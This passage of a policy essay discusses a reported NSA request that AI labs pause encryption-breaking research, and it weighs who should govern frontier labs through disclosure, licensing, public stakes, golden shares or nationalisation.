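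Other accounts are less clear. VandeHei (2026) confirmed in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked for a pause, but didn't know whether every lab had complied. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and strengthened security, and were adding safeguards to their models. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports of a request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

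The labs probably did stop at least some of this work. The Reuters sources gave a month for both Google and Anthropic, and Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds. The joint statement doesn't contradict them, since a company can leave out a pause it has agreed to keep quiet. The NSA might also be objecting more to the word "pause" than to the substance. But the main claim depends on unnamed sources.

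The best argument for a pause is that if a lab finds a practical attack on today's encryption, China could steal it. VandeHei pointed out that the labs police their own security. But Castro (2026) argued in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry and independent experts also objected.

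How much a pause protects depends on how soon someone else would make the same discovery. One Reuters source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If those estimates held for cryptography, the pause would already have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. A pause protects much more if Chinese researchers would otherwise need years to make the discovery.

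It also depends on which research stops. Defenders already know that they should replace RSA and elliptic curves, so they would learn little from a better attack on those except how much to hurry. Research on the replacements is more valuable, because it could reveal a flaw before the world has switched to them. A pause limited to attacks on the old systems would be easier to justify than a general one.

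### Who had the right to decide

The labs probably had the legal right to continue, because no published order required them to stop. Reuters couldn't establish whether the NSA intended its proposals as formal requirements, or who would enforce them. A voluntary approach has a precedent from 1981, when a group of academics and NSA representatives recommended that cryptographers send their papers to the agency before publication but remain free to ignore its advice.

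A request to a frontier lab in 2026 was less voluntary than that. The Commerce Department had lifted its controls on Anthropic's models partly because the company promised to work with the government on future models, and the department could bring the controls back. Under a unanimous 2024 Supreme Court ruling, officials may try to persuade a company to limit speech but may not coerce it. A lab could ask a court whether the NSA's request was persuasion or coercion, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown any sign of wanting to sue.

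This is why the episode is a harder test of accountability than the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in public, so two courts examined the government's reasons and published their own reasoning. When a lab and an agency agree in private, no judge examines the agreement, and each can later say that the other was responsible. VandeHei compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He still thought the government handled the encryption problem smartly, and it may well have, but outsiders can't check because they don't know what standard was applied or which models were involved.

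An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide when to reveal a weakness that affects every bank and hospital in the country. But the NSA shouldn't make that decision alone, because it gathers intelligence partly by breaking codes and can benefit from a weakness that others haven't repaired. The US government has a process in which several agencies weigh this conflict and decide whether to disclose a flaw, but Soghoian considers it unbalanced and wants NIST to speak for the government instead. Congress could set the rules but has not yet done so for this kind of research.

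### What other countries were owed

People everywhere use the same encryption, but the labs told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. European officials had to reassure the public without reliable information, according to Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected the most important details to arrive late. Some allies may have had private briefings, but officials who protect whole countries were apparently worse informed than Cloudflare, a private American internet company that was briefed, as its chief executive said publicly.

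There is good reason to limit who hears about an unrepaired weakness. If each government has a 2% chance of leaking it, telling all 27 members of the European Union creates about a 42% chance of at least one leak. The labs could also do great harm by publishing an attack before anyone had upgraded.

Other countries needed to know which algorithms to replace first and roughly how quickly, because a rushed upgrade can take important systems offline. They could reasonably expect to be told that much, but not the method, which would mainly help an attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, and a few allied cybersecurity agencies could have received the information behind that deadline on the same day as the labs' partners. Clark and Roussi (2026) reported in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* that Europeans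 now fear American intelligence agencies will have the final word on whether European systems are secure.

The proposed clearances would make this worse. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own research if the government classified it. They would then be in much the same position as the foreign staff whom the June order barred from Anthropic's models.

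### Disclosure and limits on state shareholders

The easiest remedy is to require labs to name every state-backed investor, however small, and publish any side agreement that gives an investor extra rights. Governments have good reason to want this. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred countries, and rigged many of the machines so the two agencies could read the messages. The customers, some of them American allies, did not know who owned the company.

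Disclosure's main fault is that it covers only what someone has written down. A lab hoping for a future investment can become more cautious even when there is no agreement for it to disclose. But labs could also publish how often governments ask them to delay a model or stop some research. In 2014, American internet companies won the right to publish rough counts of national-security requests for their users' data, so a similar count needn't reveal any secrets.

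A cap on state-backed stakes would do very little, though it would be simple to enforce and US law already limits foreigners to 25% of an airline's voting shares. At Anthropic's listing price, a 5% cap would still let a state own about $55 billion of shares, more than MGX's entire first fund. A much lower cap would limit states' shareholdings, but a state could still lend the lab money or build its data centres, either of which may give the state more influence than shares do.

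### Licences, appeals and allied votes

Congress could instead pass a law that says which models need a licence, what tests they must pass, and how soon the government must decide. The licensing agency would have to give written reasons, and the lab could appeal to a court. This is the only remedy that supplies an explanation, a standard and a sanction together. It would also address both opposing worries, since elected legislators would set the limits and officials couldn't impose new ones at short notice.

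Its main fault is that it is slow. The D.C. Circuit took 205 days to rule on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, and a model can be out of date by then. The law would need to require a quick first ruling, perhaps within two weeks, while the full case continued. Judges would also have to test evidence kept secret from the company. Britain deals with this by appointing security-cleared lawyers to argue for the excluded party, which is imperfect but better than taking the government's word.

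Allies would still have no say under a domestic licence. The United States could agree to make decisions about foreign access jointly, as Cocom's members did about exports to the Soviet bloc. Giving every member a veto would make these decisions slow, but having no vetoes could be unfair to the minority. Choosing the members would also be difficult. If the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration voted, Qatar and the UAE would help decide which models Europeans could use, while the EU would have no vote. Giving allies a right to advance notice and a written explanation would be less ambitious and more likely to survive a crisis.

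### When the regulator is also an owner

Governments can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, paying with grants it had already awarded but not yet paid out. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so the stake gave it a financial interest in Intel but hardly any new power to hold the company accountable.

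OpenAI reportedly floated a similar idea in 2026, under which a US fund would get 5% of the company. At OpenAI's last valuation, that stake would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. The terms would matter more than the percentage. The stake would spread some of the gains from AI, which is a reasonable aim, but it wouldn't by itself give the public any say in what OpenAI does.

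The main fault of public ownership is that it gives the government a conflict of interest. Suppose the government owns 10% of a lab worth $1 trillion and is considering a safety rule that would reduce the lab's value by 5%. The public's stake would lose $5 billion. If the rule would prevent $20 billion of harm, the government should adopt it anyway. But the loss would appear in the share price the same day, whereas the harm prevented is uncertain and may never be visible, so officials who want the investment to do well may put too much weight on the loss.

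Owning part of only one lab would be worse. If the government held 10% of a lab, and blacklisting a competitor moved $20 billion of value to that lab, the government would gain $2 billion. Even if the blacklisting were justified, the competitor would have good reason to doubt it. A similar conflict already exists in chip exports. The US government takes a cut of Nvidia's H200 sales to China, so it earns more when it approves more of them.

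The government already collects 21% of corporate profits in tax, which gives it a larger interest in most companies than a 10% stake would. Few people think this disqualifies it from regulating them, so it is fair to ask why a stake should. One difference is that the tax applies to all American companies alike, which gives officials little reason to favour one lab over another. A public fund could also limit favouritism by owning the same fraction of every lab and keeping its managers separate from the regulators. The government would still have a reason to regulate the industry as a whole leniently.

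### Golden shares and nationalisation

A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, whatever fraction of the company it represents. The US government got one in June 2025 when it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. The share lets the government block steps such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration reportedly threatened to use its veto. A similar share in a frontier lab could let a government block a sale to foreigners or the transfer of model weights.

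The problem with a golden share is that its holder may have no standard to follow. At US Steel, the veto belongs to Donald Trump while he is president and to two government departments afterwards. European judges have reviewed many golden shares and struck down several because they gave governments too much discretion. In 2002, however, the EU's highest court upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies because the government could act only on specific grounds and within strict time limits, had to give written reasons, and was subject to review by a court. A golden share on those terms would work much like a licensing system with a right of appeal.

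Nationalisation would settle whether the company or the government decides, but it would be expensive, since the US Constitution requires fair compensation and Anthropic's outstanding shares alone were worth about $1.1 trillion at the listing price. American taxpayers would be paying Gulf funds along with the other shareholders. A more serious problem is that nobody outside the government could refuse an order, and officials who wanted to hide a misuse of the models would no longer need a private company's help. Unless Congress, the courts and independent auditors also had access, the government would have the kind of exclusive control that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned about.
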